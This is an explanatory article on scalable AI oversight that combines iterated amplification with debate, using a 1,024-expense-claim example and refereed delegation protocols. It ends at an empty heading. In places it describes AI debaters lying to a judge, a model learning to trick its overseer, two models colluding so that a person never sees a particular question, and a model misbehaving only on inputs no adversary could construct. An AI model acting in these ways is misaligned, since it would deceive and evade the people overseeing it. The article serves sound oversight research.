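# Combining debate and amplification to settle disagreements inside decomposed AI oversight

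## Amplification, debate and conflicting sub-answers

Amplification and debate are two methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that a person cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. Amplification splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The two methods can be combined when two copies in an amplified system return answers that cannot both be right. A debate between the copies is one way to decide which answer goes into the final result.

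Both methods respond to a shortage of training signal, meaning the labels, scores or demonstrations from which a model learns. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably score a design for a city's transit system when a model proposes it, and waiting ten years to see how it turns out is too slow for training. Developers can use a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction instead, but a model that maximises it may learn to manipulate the users.

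### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues have a person, H, work with several copies of a model, X, which at first answers at random. They train X on what the group produces. Each round has four steps.

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another subquestion, which may depend on the answer to the last one, and continues up to a fixed number. H then writes an answer, A, to the original question.
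2. A second model, H′, studies the records of these sessions and learns to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. H′ exists to save human time.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same manner, which yields a large stock of question-and-answer pairs.
4. X trains on those pairs and learns to go from Q to A directly, without the subquestions in between.

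Steps 1 to 3 are amplification. Step 4 is distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce the answers of an amplified system. In the implementation, all four steps run at the same time, and H′ has to keep learning because X's replies keep changing. In early rounds the copies return noise, so H answers whatever is easy without them, and X learns those easy answers. H can then give X the easy parts of slightly harder questions. At each point H with the copies' help is modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match H's assisted answers, which improve as X does.

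According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person, H, must be able to identify clear smaller parts of a task and do the very smallest parts alone. To defend a computer network, for example, H might separate attacks on the servers from attacks on the routers and then ask how the two could interact. The smallest parts would be questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

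Subquestions can have subquestions of their own, so the procedure forms a decomposition tree, with the original question at the root and questions that can be judged directly at the leaves. The tree's width is the number of subquestions under each node, and its depth is the number of levels between the root and the leaves. An aggregator is the rule that turns the answers to a node's subquestions into the node's own answer, such as addition, a logical AND, a majority vote or someone's overall judgement. A subsystem is any copy, model or branch that answers a subquestion.

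Each training round splits a question only once instead of running the whole tree, and X answers the sub-questions from what it has already learned. The finished model may therefore reach its answers by a process very different from the decomposition, and it keeps no record of the lower levels.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The model, X, needed somewhat more training than a model that learned from the correct answers, and reached comparable accuracy. Learning to imitate the decompositions took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. A hand-written program replaced the human, H, in every experiment, so the experiments did not test whether people can decompose real tasks this way.

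*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme as training a model M to imitate a person who answers questions with access to M. If the imitation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, M would behave like a person consulting copies of herself, each of whom consults further copies, without end. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), gave this ideal the recursive acronym HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated it on the podcast AXRP with the question of where to go on holiday. One copy of you looks up flight prices, another climates, and a third travel restrictions. The claim behind HCH is that a tree of people who are all trying to give good answers will give answers that serve people's interests.

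HCH is a limit that real training can only approach. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) gives the example of chess. An infinite tree of people could play perfectly by assigning every possible continuation to somebody, whereas a distilled model has to produce its move in one fast computation. A commenter under Christiano's post also raised a logical worry. The definition describes a fixed point, a way of answering that reproduces itself when a person consults something that already answers that way. There are probably many such fixed points, and some may be strange.

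### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from the same shortage of training signal and propose a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. To save human time, a model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

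Their example is also about choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Most considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers, never come up because each debater uses its turn to make the point that most damages the other's case. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game and counting the score.

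Debate relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Any support for a false answer must contain a false step. The liar has to defend all of that support, while the opponent only has to expose one flaw in it. Harth explains that if the critic could attack any step, chose one, and found no flaw there, the judge should also accept the steps that nobody attacked. This inference is only as reliable as the critic. As Barnes said on AXRP, a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. This is why proponents of debate insist on evenly matched opponents, ideally two copies of one model trained through self-play.

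The 2018 paper supports the claim with one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. With pixels from the debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so much of the honest side's advantage came from committing the liar to one digit. The programs could reveal only real pixels, though, while debaters who use language can make false statements. Irving and colleagues also worry that judges may hold on to their existing beliefs, and that arguments may rest on concepts the judge does not understand.

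### What the PSPACE result says

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, here called J, that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If J answers questions alone, it can handle the class P. If a single AI system may offer J a statement x to check, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Adding an opponent who replies with y changes the condition for a "yes" to

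∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads: there is a statement x such that, whatever reply y the opponent gives to question q, J still accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of turns the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. Counting an exponentially large collection of objects falls within PSPACE, provided that each object is easy to check.

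The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes, that the judge applies J without error, and that the question has an exact answer. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to cover all of PSPACE. The result is useful because it shows that a weak judge does not by itself limit what debate can supervise.

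Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that the honest debater in the original scheme may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their protocols need only a polynomial number, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided the debaters can write out reasoning that a patient person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on all n inputs, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 inputs. Both debaters in this result have unlimited computing power. Whether real agents would choose the honest strategy is a separate question. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences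 via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and never analyses it.

### What each method leaves open

In theory, amplification and debate can solve the same problems. Irving and colleagues match them to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, amplification to recursion of polynomial depth and debate to adversarial games of polynomial length. In practice, the methods differ in who answers the subquestions. Amplification gives each one to an independent copy of the model with no stake in the final result, while debate leaves them to a debater already committed to a position on the root question. Harth describes the same contrast in terms of the question tree, where amplification trains on a node and its children and debate trains on a path from the root to a leaf.

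Amplification gives H sub-answers but no general procedure for resolving conflicts between them. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had the decomposing program return a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. They also wrote a tie-break for the shortest-path problem. If two calls proposed different first steps along the route, the program asked a further question about distances and took the closer one. That sort of rule works for graphs, but a city official with two incompatible cost estimates for a tram line has no equivalent. Amplification would allow the official to ask which estimate is right as a new subquestion, but another copy of the same model would answer it, and nobody would be assigned to look for mistakes in that answer.

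Debate supplies an opponent, but the dispute has to narrow to something the judge can decide. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Barnes described a harder case on AXRP, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked across all its training data. No short argument can confirm that, and the judge cannot go through the training data every time the rule comes up. An amplified system can help debaters narrow a dispute because it has already broken the question into a tree of subquestions, which they can follow down to the leaves.

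### An example: 700 or 699?

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,024 expense claims are allowable under its travel policy. A person can judge any single claim in about two minutes by reading the receipt and the policy. The amplified system repeatedly splits the pile in half until, after ten rounds, each piece is a single claim. The tree has width 2, depth 10 and 1,024 leaves, and the aggregator is addition. One of the toy problems in the 2018 experiments has the same structure, since it sums a function by splitting the inputs in two and adding the results. One run of the system returns a total of 700 allowable claims, and another returns 699.

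When the two totals differ by one, the runs may disagree on more than one claim. If both runs added correctly, they disagree on an odd number of claims, such as nine, with five verdicts raising the first total and four lowering it. Both totals can also be wrong, because the runs may share a mistake.

The least demanding response is to do a third run and vote on the total. This needs at most another 1,024 model verdicts and no human time. It shows which total is more common, if any two agree, but not which claims the runs disagree on. Voting on each claim separately is more reliable. Suppose each verdict has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, independently of the rest. Only about 36% of runs will then judge every claim correctly, so totals will often differ. If three runs vote on each claim, the majority verdicts will all be correct about 99.7% of the time. This calculation depends on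 the errors being independent. If the model misapplies the rule on hotel minibars, every copy will make the same error and they will vote unanimously for the wrong verdict.

A full recount by a person takes about 34 hours. It gives the correct total, according to that person's reading of the policy, and identifies every verdict that either run got wrong. No other method reveals as much. But the time required grows in proportion to the number of claims, and the system was built to spare people that work.

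In a debate, each run defends its total. By repeatedly halving the pile, the two can reach a single disputed claim in ten steps, which the person then judges. This takes the person two minutes plus the time to follow the exchange. The ruling identifies one mistake by one run, but it does not prove that the other run's total is correct, since both may have misjudged another claim. Any confidence in the total as a whole comes from the opponent's incentive, since it stood to win by naming any other mistake it knew of and named none.

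For 1,024 claims with complete records, a program could and should compare the two lists of verdicts and flag every difference without human effort. But a distilled model that answers "how many of these 512 are allowable?" in one step produces no list to compare, and in larger problems the tree may be too big for anyone to write out.

### Three kinds of conflict

The argument over 700 and 699 is easy to settle if the runs disagree about a fact. Suppose claim 417 is a taxi fare and the policy excludes weekends. One copy reads the date on the receipt as Saturday 14 March and the other as Monday 16 March. The person can look at the receipt to see which copy is right.

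The runs may instead have read the subquestion differently. Suppose claim 417 is now a dinner for two, and the policy covers only one person's share. One copy counts a partly allowable claim as allowable and the other does not. They agree on what is on the receipt, so checking it again will not help. Anyone who rules on the dinner is in effect choosing a meaning for "allowable", and that meaning ought to apply to all 1,024 claims, including those on which both runs agreed. The remedy is to rewrite the question and count again. Amplification is prone to this kind of conflict because each copy receives its subquestion on its own and must guess what the wording leaves out.

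Finally, the runs can agree on every claim and differ over how to combine them. Suppose an employee has submitted the same hotel bill twice, and the two copies have landed in different halves of the pile. Each is allowable when judged alone. One run adds the counts from the two halves and gets 700 allowable claims, while the other notices the duplicate and gets 699. Rulings on individual claims can't resolve this disagreement, because it arises at the root, where the judge has to decide whether simply adding the counts was right. That is easy for expense claims. For the transit system, Christiano and colleagues observe that combining the sub-answers takes value judgements, such as how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. Two subsystems could agree on the cost of every line and the number of passengers at every stop, and still recommend different networks. Irving and colleagues are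 confident that debate handles considerations that combine by a simple operation like addition, but are unsure whether it gives the right outcome in general.

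## Four places for debate inside an amplified system

In the expense-claims example, the debate was over the totals from two finished runs of the tree, but debate can also be used elsewhere. Researchers have described four arrangements, some in much more detail than others. In debate on conflict, the tree runs more than once, and a debate happens only where the runs disagree. In debate in place of the tree, nobody runs the whole tree, and two debaters follow a single branch of it. With amplified debaters, each argument comes from a person working with copies of a model. With an amplified judge, the debaters can be ordinary models, but the judge may send subquestions to assistants.

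| Design | What starts a debate | What the judge sees | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on conflict | Two runs answer the same subquestion differently | That subquestion, both answers and the exchange about them | Possibly nothing; the rulings can serve as new training labels |
| Debate in place of the tree | Every training question | One path from the root to a leaf | The debaters, through winning and losing |
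| Amplified debaters | The amplified system finds the opening argument insufficient | All the arguments, with a record of how each came about | One model that plays every role |
| Amplified judge | Every training question | The exchange, plus the assistants' answers | The debaters, and later the assistants |

### Debate on conflict

This design has no published specification. A developer would first have to decide which answers to compare. Suppose both runs halve the pile of 1,024 claims in the same way. If the system looks inside a half only when the two totals for it differ, it will miss conflicts that cancel out, such as one claim that only the first run allowed and another that only the second run allowed. Comparing the verdicts claim by claim catches both. But in amplification the person chooses the subquestions, so one run might split the pile by department and the other by month, and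 the two runs would then share no subquestions between the root and the single claims.

Two runs take 2,048 model verdicts. At the earlier rate of one independent error in a thousand verdicts, the runs will disagree on an average of about two claims, and the person will spend about four minutes on rulings, plus the time to read the arguments. Both runs will misjudge the same claim in only about one pile in a thousand. If the person always rules correctly, the total will be right about 99.9% of the time, which is slightly better than a vote among three runs and takes a third fewer model verdicts. But if every copy misreads the rule on hotel minibars, the runs will agree on those claims and no debate will start.

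*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar published protocol. Two AI consultants answer each question separately, and the protocol applies only when their answers differ. It has no tree, and the consultants cooperate instead of competing. In each turn, they look for the crux (the premise, inference or subquestion on which they disagree), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer. On three benchmarks of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with standard debate.

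Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to what each protocol leaves for the judge to do. Debaters who aren't allowed to concede always end in disagreement, and a judge too weak to follow the dispute can do little better than chance. Consultants who are allowed to concede often reach agreement, and then the judge mostly has to accept it. Allowing concessions suits factual disputes such as the one over the misread taxi receipt, since the copy that misread it could look again. However, the consultants can agree on the wrong answer. The analysis assumes that they reason reliably and follow instructions, and it covers only questions on which one of them starts out right. The result therefore supports letting subsystems try to resolve honest mistakes before they debate, but it is not evidence about deceptive subsystems.

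### Debate in place of the tree

Irving and colleagues described this design in 2018. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit by halving the range, as the debaters halved the pile of expense claims. In work at OpenAI in late 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues likewise had debaters choose one claim and confined the next round to it. Debaters can therefore focus on a small fraction of the full argument, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

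*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives q^d as the number of checks needed to visit every leaf of a tree with width q and depth d. For the expense claims that is 2^10, or 1,024 checks, while a debate down one branch needs only one. The reduction in computation may be much smaller, because a debater who asserts that 352 of the first 512 claims are allowable has to get that number either from a model that has learned to produce it in one step or from 512 verdicts worked out beforehand.

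Some questions need far fewer steps in a debate than in an amplification tree. Suppose the company asks which of the 1,024 claims is the largest. Alice names one, Bob names a larger one if he can, and the judge compares the two amounts. A tree that compares claims in pairs needs ten levels to find it. Debate has no such shortcut for counting. Irving and colleagues point out that even to average a large data set, a debate has to go through smaller and smaller subsets, and the person judging has to understand how the debaters specify each one.

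Irving's intuition for the difference, given in a later online discussion, was that a person may find it hard to ask the subquestion that exposes a flaw. Christiano added that he saw the choice of subquestions as the main advantage of debate. Training may never reach an error deep in an amplification tree, but a debater has an incentive to steer towards it because exposing it can help win the debate.

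An amplified system can get some of this benefit without any argument. Evan Hubinger, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a method in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), after a conversation with Irving and Buck Shlegeris. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the training loop that alternates the two. Hubinger adds an adversary, a second model that learns to predict how well the main model will answer a given question. Training on the expense claims would go roughly as follows.

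1. A person splits the pile into two halves and asks how many claims in each are allowable.
2. The adversary predicts how well the main model will do on each half.
3. The procedure goes down into the half with the worse prediction and splits it in turn. The main model answers for the other half directly. Some random noise in the scores ensures that other branches get an occasional visit.
4. On the way back up, the person combines each pair of answers, or asks for two more subquestions if they do not suffice.
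5. The main model trains on the answers that result, and the adversary trains on how far its predictions were off.

If the person needs no extra subquestions, one pass visits 11 of the tree's 2,047 nodes. In later rounds, the person steps in only where the adversary has little confidence in the main model. After training, the adversary can also help someone audit an answer. With a perfect adversary, an auditor could find a wrong verdict among the 1,024 at the bottom of the tree by following the worst prediction at each level, ten levels down.

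This scheme chooses a branch without anyone arguing or judging an exchange, so it is not a form of debate. Hubinger said it was not a proposal for building an aligned general AI. If either model becomes much stronger than the other, the adversary's predictions may stop being useful. Two models with their own goals could cooperate to ensure the person almost never sees a particular question. The main model might also misbehave only on an input that no adversary could construct, such as one containing the factors of a very large number.

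Rohin Shah, who covered the proposal in his *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that it always sends exactly one subquestion of each pair down for closer treatment, even though the adversary might consider both answers good or both bad. He suggested a separate weighted coin flip for each subquestion, so that the procedure could pursue neither, one or both.

### Amplified debaters

Hubinger proposed the third arrangement in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* in February 2020. Amplification trains a model to imitate, and he wanted to guide that training with an added reward based on who wins a debate.

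Shah asked why imitation would need the help. One possible reason was that the task suits training by reward, as an Atari game does. The other was that a model with limited capacity cannot imitate perfectly, and imitation training gives it no signal about which errors matter. Hubinger confirmed that he meant the second reason. In the discussion with Irving, Christiano had illustrated this problem with a robot that learns to pick up a glass by copying an expert's movements. The robot could stay close to the expert's movements at every moment and still miss the glass. Similarly, a measure of distance between texts may rate "the total is 701" as very close to "the total is 700".

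Participants in that discussion disagreed somewhat about whether a reward also lets a system do things that imitation can't. Wei Dai, a researcher who often comments on these proposals, gave the example of designing a strong cipher, where one subtask is to try to break each candidate. Dai thought the overseer in amplification would need to be an expert codebreaker to lay out that subtask, whereas the judge of a debate only has to recognise a successful attack. Christiano answered that amplification can copy trial and error. The person asks for two solutions from the model and one random candidate, evaluates all three and keeps the best. But this also copies the dangers of trial and error, so he would prefer a safer way to split the task.

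In Hubinger's training procedure below, the amplification operator Amp(M) denotes a person who answers a question with access to the model M.

1. Draw a question Q from the training questions and start an empty history.
2. Amp(M) gives the next argument about Q in light of the history. The argument should include the answer that this side favours.
3. Add the argument to the history, along with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it. The trace must hold enough detail for someone to inspect the model's internal workings with transparency tools.
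4. Ask Amp(M) whether the argument is a sufficient answer to Q. If it is not, return to step 2 for the other side's turn.
5. Once the exchange stops, ask Amp(M) whether the even-numbered arguments, counting from zero, were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones. The answer decides the winner.
6. Train M on a combination of three signals.

The same amplified system thus supplies both debaters, decides whether they continue, and picks the winner, so the judge in this proposal is amplified too. A person doesn't need to take part every time, because some calls go to M alone under a rule based on an estimate of when human input is worthwhile. Inside Amp(M), the person consults a saved copy of M, which the procedure updates regularly.

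The three training signals are a reward for winning, an imitation loss and a penalty for catastrophic behaviour. With fixed weights α and β, M would learn to minimise something of the form

D(M(Q′), Amp(M)(Q′)) − αR + βC.

Here Q′ is any question that came up during the procedure, and D measures how far M's own answer is from the amplified answer. R is the debate reward, which is higher for the winner than for the loser. C is the probability that M will behave catastrophically, which Amp(M) estimates while looking for situations that would trigger such behaviour. Hubinger also suggests maximising R while keeping imitation above some minimum standard, or making imitation part of the reward.

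Suppose the person asks two copies of M about the two halves of the pile, hears 352 and 348, and argues for 700. If Amp(M) finds this sufficient, the exchange ends after one argument. Nobody opposed it, so the reward for winning carries no information. Apart from the penalty, the only training left is to have M answer 700 where Amp(M) answered 700, which is ordinary amplification. If Amp(M) finds the argument insufficient, the other side gets a turn and may argue for 699 because one of its copies noticed a duplicate hotel bill. The verdict now matters, and the longer the exchange goes on, the more M's training depends on which argument holds up against objections, as in pure debate.

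Hubinger likes this because the mixture adjusts itself, with debates stopping at once where amplification gives good answers and continuing where it gives poor ones. That holds only if the amplified system can tell a poor answer from a good one. If every copy misreads the minibar rule, Amp(M) will consult those copies and accept the wrong total after one argument.

A developer can also control the mixture directly by annealing, which here means reducing one signal's influence to zero over the course of training. If the debate reward fades out, the process tends towards HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people, and if imitation fades out, towards whatever strategy wins debates. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger expects that developers will usually prefer to end with imitation, since HCH is easier to understand than the result of a competition.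 It is unclear, though, whether M would keep the skills it learned from the reward once the reward was gone. Hubinger considers debate a good candidate for the reward because doing well at it should go along with imitating HCH well, but he also warns that a model rewarded for changing what a person does may learn to trick that person.

In the expense claims example, an exchange of two arguments takes five sessions of Amp(M): two to argue, two to decide whether to go on and one to pick the winner. If each session takes the person two minutes, one training question takes ten minutes. If the person joins only one session in ten, the average falls to one minute per question. Each session about the total might call on just two copies of M, one for each half. There's no final check of a receipt unless a debater brings one up, so the person may never look at any of the 1,024 claims.

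### Shah's objection and a doubt about the reward

Shah objected that Hubinger's procedure may lose the reason for trusting debate. That reason is the hope that honesty is the equilibrium of the zero-sum game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that self-play finds this equilibrium. Shah saw nothing in the combined training that would force M to reach it. Hubinger answered that the debate reward is still zero-sum and that self-play still drives the model towards the equilibrium if imitation fades out. If imitation remains, the training signal combines it with the debate reward.

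Shah then pointed to the person inside Amp(M). M advises this person, who makes the argument and isn't trying to win a zero-sum game. In Shah's rock-paper-scissors example, a model advises a player who dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead 33% of the time. The model should then recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. A third of the paper recommendations turn into rock, so the player ends up using each move equally often, which no opponent can exploit. But the model's advice no longer matches good play. The equivalent in a debate would be a model that exaggerates its points because it has learned that the person will tone them down.

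Shah also suggested two answers to the objection. The first is that anyone reliable enough to serve as the person in amplification might not distort the advice much, since a person with a model's help is supposed to be more capable than the model alone. The second is that it may be enough for M's advice to lead the person to give true and useful arguments, whatever the advice looks like. Shah noticed that the second answer might conflict with the imitation loss, and it does in this example. The reward pulls M towards recommending paper half the time, while imitation pulls M towards the player's actual behaviour, which is to play paper a third of the time. With imitation alone, the player would drop a third of the remaining paper in every round, so its share would shrink from 33% to 22%, then to 15%, and eventually towards zero.

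Hubinger agreed with Shah's general line of reply. He mostly wants the process to end as amplification, so a somewhat different debate equilibrium does not worry him much. He also expects M and Amp(M) to be nearly identical by the end, so a developer who preferred debate could still recover its equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors game, however, the two become identical only when M never recommends paper, and a player who never plays paper is easy to beat. Hubinger's answer therefore depends on people's habits doing little to distort the advice, or on people noticing the distortion and correcting it with the model's help. The game is a harsh test because its player never learns, but real people also have stubborn habits of judgement.

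Another reader doubted that the reward would train the two sides to oppose each other. If the judge can recognise the right answer, M earns the same reward for giving it on an even turn as on an odd one. M may then learn to state the answer as soon as possible, whichever side it is on. The reader thought the history resembled the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which passes a running summary from one step to the next, more than it resembled a contest. The reader expected training to produce a model that uses the history to end the exchange and to bring the person's response into line with its own. The reader also worried that a weak M might never satisfy Amp(M), so the exchange would never stop.

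Proponents of debate would welcome a model that gives the right answer on either side, but such a model may get no practice at finding faults. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. They mention keeping a pool of opponents from different stages of training as a possible remedy, but don't guarantee that it works. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a broader version of the worry about weak models. If the training task is too simple, ordinary human feedback is enough, and if it is too complex for current systems, this kind of training can't get started.

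### An amplified judge

In the fourth arrangement, assistants help the judge. Suppose two debaters have halved a disputed set of claims five times, leaving 32. An unaided judge can let them halve it five more times and then check one claim in two minutes, or check all 32 in a little over an hour. An amplified judge can stop the debate there and have assistants check and count the 32 claims, which takes 32 model verdicts and almost no human time. The assistants also have no stake in who wins. But they may be copies of the model that produced the dispute, in which case the judge is relying on the kind of answer the debate was meant to check.

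The idea has several sources. In the discussion with Irving, Christiano described a form of amplification in which the AI offers two answers and a person asks it subquestions to decide which is better. He called this very similar to debate, except that the sub-answers don't have to support one side's case. Recursive reward modelling, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as similar to amplification, also trains agents on simpler subproblems and uses them to help with harder ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes an interactive debate in which the judge questions the debaters. This gives the judge more information, but all of it comes from debaters who are each arguing for their own answer.

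Abram Demski sketched a way to train such a judge in the comments under his post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A critic argued that a judge who consults smaller debates is assuming that claims lower in the tree are correct. Demski conceded that the problems are similar and that a developer cannot amplify the judge while the debaters are still untrustworthy. He therefore proposed training in stages. The debaters first train with an unaided judge until they stop making claims that a single honest reply could refute. The developer then freezes that version of the debaters and gives it to the judge as an assistant. With its help, the judge can verify more statements and recognise subtler refutations, so the debaters train again under a stricter standard. They may become less honest for a while as they look for ways to exploit the new judge. Once their behaviour stabilises, the developer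 freezes the new version and repeats the process.

The judge of the expense claims might start by checking single receipts. The assistants from that stage could then help with pairs of claims, and those from the next stage with groups of four, so ten stages of training would cover the whole pile. Each stage depends on the one before it, so if the frozen assistants still misread the minibar rule, the judge will reward debaters who misread it too. Demski offered the scheme as a reason to trust each level if we trust the level below. He said he had no training procedure that would make even the first level honest.

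## Tracing a disagreement to one checkable step

Suppose Alice defends the total of 700 allowable expense claims and Bob defends 699. Each states how many claims are allowable in the first 512 and in the last 512. The judge, or a simple program, checks that each side's two numbers add up to its total. If they do, Alice and Bob must disagree about at least one half, or their totals would match. They split a half they disagree about the same way and continue until one claim is left. A dispute might run as follows.

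| Round | Claims still in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count | Count both give for the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | 352 | 351 | 348 |
| 2 | 257–512 | 182 | 181 | 170 |
| 3 | 385–512 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| 4 | 385–448 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| 5 | 417–448 | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| 6 | 417–432 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 417–424 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 417–420 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 417–418 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 417 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

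The judge now reads the receipt for claim 417. Doubling the number of claims adds only one round, so a dispute over a million claims would take 20 rounds.

If the judge allows the claim, Bob was wrong about it, but Alice's total is still unproven. Her total is claim 417 plus the ten counts in the last column, which cover the other 1,023 claims, and nobody has checked those counts.

The ruling can go against the side with the correct total. Suppose the two runs disagree on nine claims, five that only Alice allowed and four that only Bob allowed. Alice is right about eight of them and wrongly allowed the ninth. If the runs made no other errors, the correct total is 699, which is Bob's. He reached it by luck, since he wrongly refused four claims and wrongly allowed four others, and these errors cancelled out. If the dispute leads to any of those eight claims, Bob loses. The proofs about debate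 rule this out by assuming an honest debater who gets every intermediate count right as well as the total. If Bob knew the correct count for each half, he would find Alice's count one too high in the half containing her mistake, and he could follow that difference down through each level to the claim she wrongly allowed.

When Alice and Bob disagree about both halves, someone has to choose which half to pursue, and the choice can decide the winner. In their debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose among the disputed points. They meant this rule to be conservative, since the honest debater then has to win on whichever point its opponent picks.

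### Refereed delegation

Cryptographers had already used this kind of search to check rented computers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who pays several powerful servers to run a program but trusts none of them. Its method, refereed delegation of computation, gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying idea of a weak checker facing several powerful parties, one of whom is honest, to earlier work by Feige and colleagues.

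*Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchains, describes the procedure for two servers that do not collude.

1. Both servers run the same program on the same input. If they return the same result, the client accepts it.
2. If the results differ, the client asks each server for the state of the computation at the halfway point, meaning everything the program has in memory. To avoid sending all of it, each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the state. Finding two different states with the same hash is infeasible.
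3. If the two hashes match, the client looks for the disagreement in the second half of the computation. Otherwise it looks in the first half. It keeps halving in this way.
4. The search ends at a single step, with matching hashes before it and different hashes after it. The client asks for the full state before the step, checks it against the hash that both servers gave, and runs the step itself.

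Such a step must exist because the servers started from the same input and finished with different results. The hashes also prevent either server from changing an earlier state once it learns which steps the search is narrowing to. In the expense example, the state could be a running tally of allowable claims. Alice and Bob both have 282 after claim 416, but after claim 417 Alice has 283 and Bob still has 282.

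Canetti and colleagues adapted the protocol to ordinary x86 processors and built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. They tested it on live cloud servers and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, also includes a protocol that needs only one round of messages. It covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that split well into parallel parts, but it stays secure even if a cheating server has unlimited computing power. According to *Refereed Learning*, one of the 2013 protocols is used commercially, where it gives competing parties a reason to be truthful.

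The client relies on at least one server being honest. When the servers agree on the result, the client checks nothing. When they disagree, the client trusts the state before the disputed step because both servers agree on it and one of them is honest. The same assumption would let the ruling on claim 417 settle the total in the expense dispute, because if either Alice or Bob always gives correct counts, the ten counts on which they agree are correct.

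"Honest" here means running the program correctly, regardless of intent, so copies of a model that all misread the minibar rule do not qualify. The client's last step is also easier than a debate judge's, because a program fixes exactly what each step should produce, while a person checking a receipt against a travel policy can make a mistake.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that two AI models may differ in ability and might both be untruthful. They design checks for a single AI system instead. Some of these checks work when a computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements it uses are wrong. Suppose the company only wants to know whether at least 600 claims are allowable, and the true number is 700. To support a false "no", a system would have to misreport at least 101 verdicts. A person who rechecked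 50 claims at random would miss every error only about half a percent of the time, and the work would take 100 minutes.

An exact total is not robust, because one wrong verdict changes it. The same sample of 50 would catch a single error only about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can cover every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker would have to verify them all. An opponent is most useful here, because one who knows where the error is can point to it. Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

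### Questioning a copy that has not seen the debate

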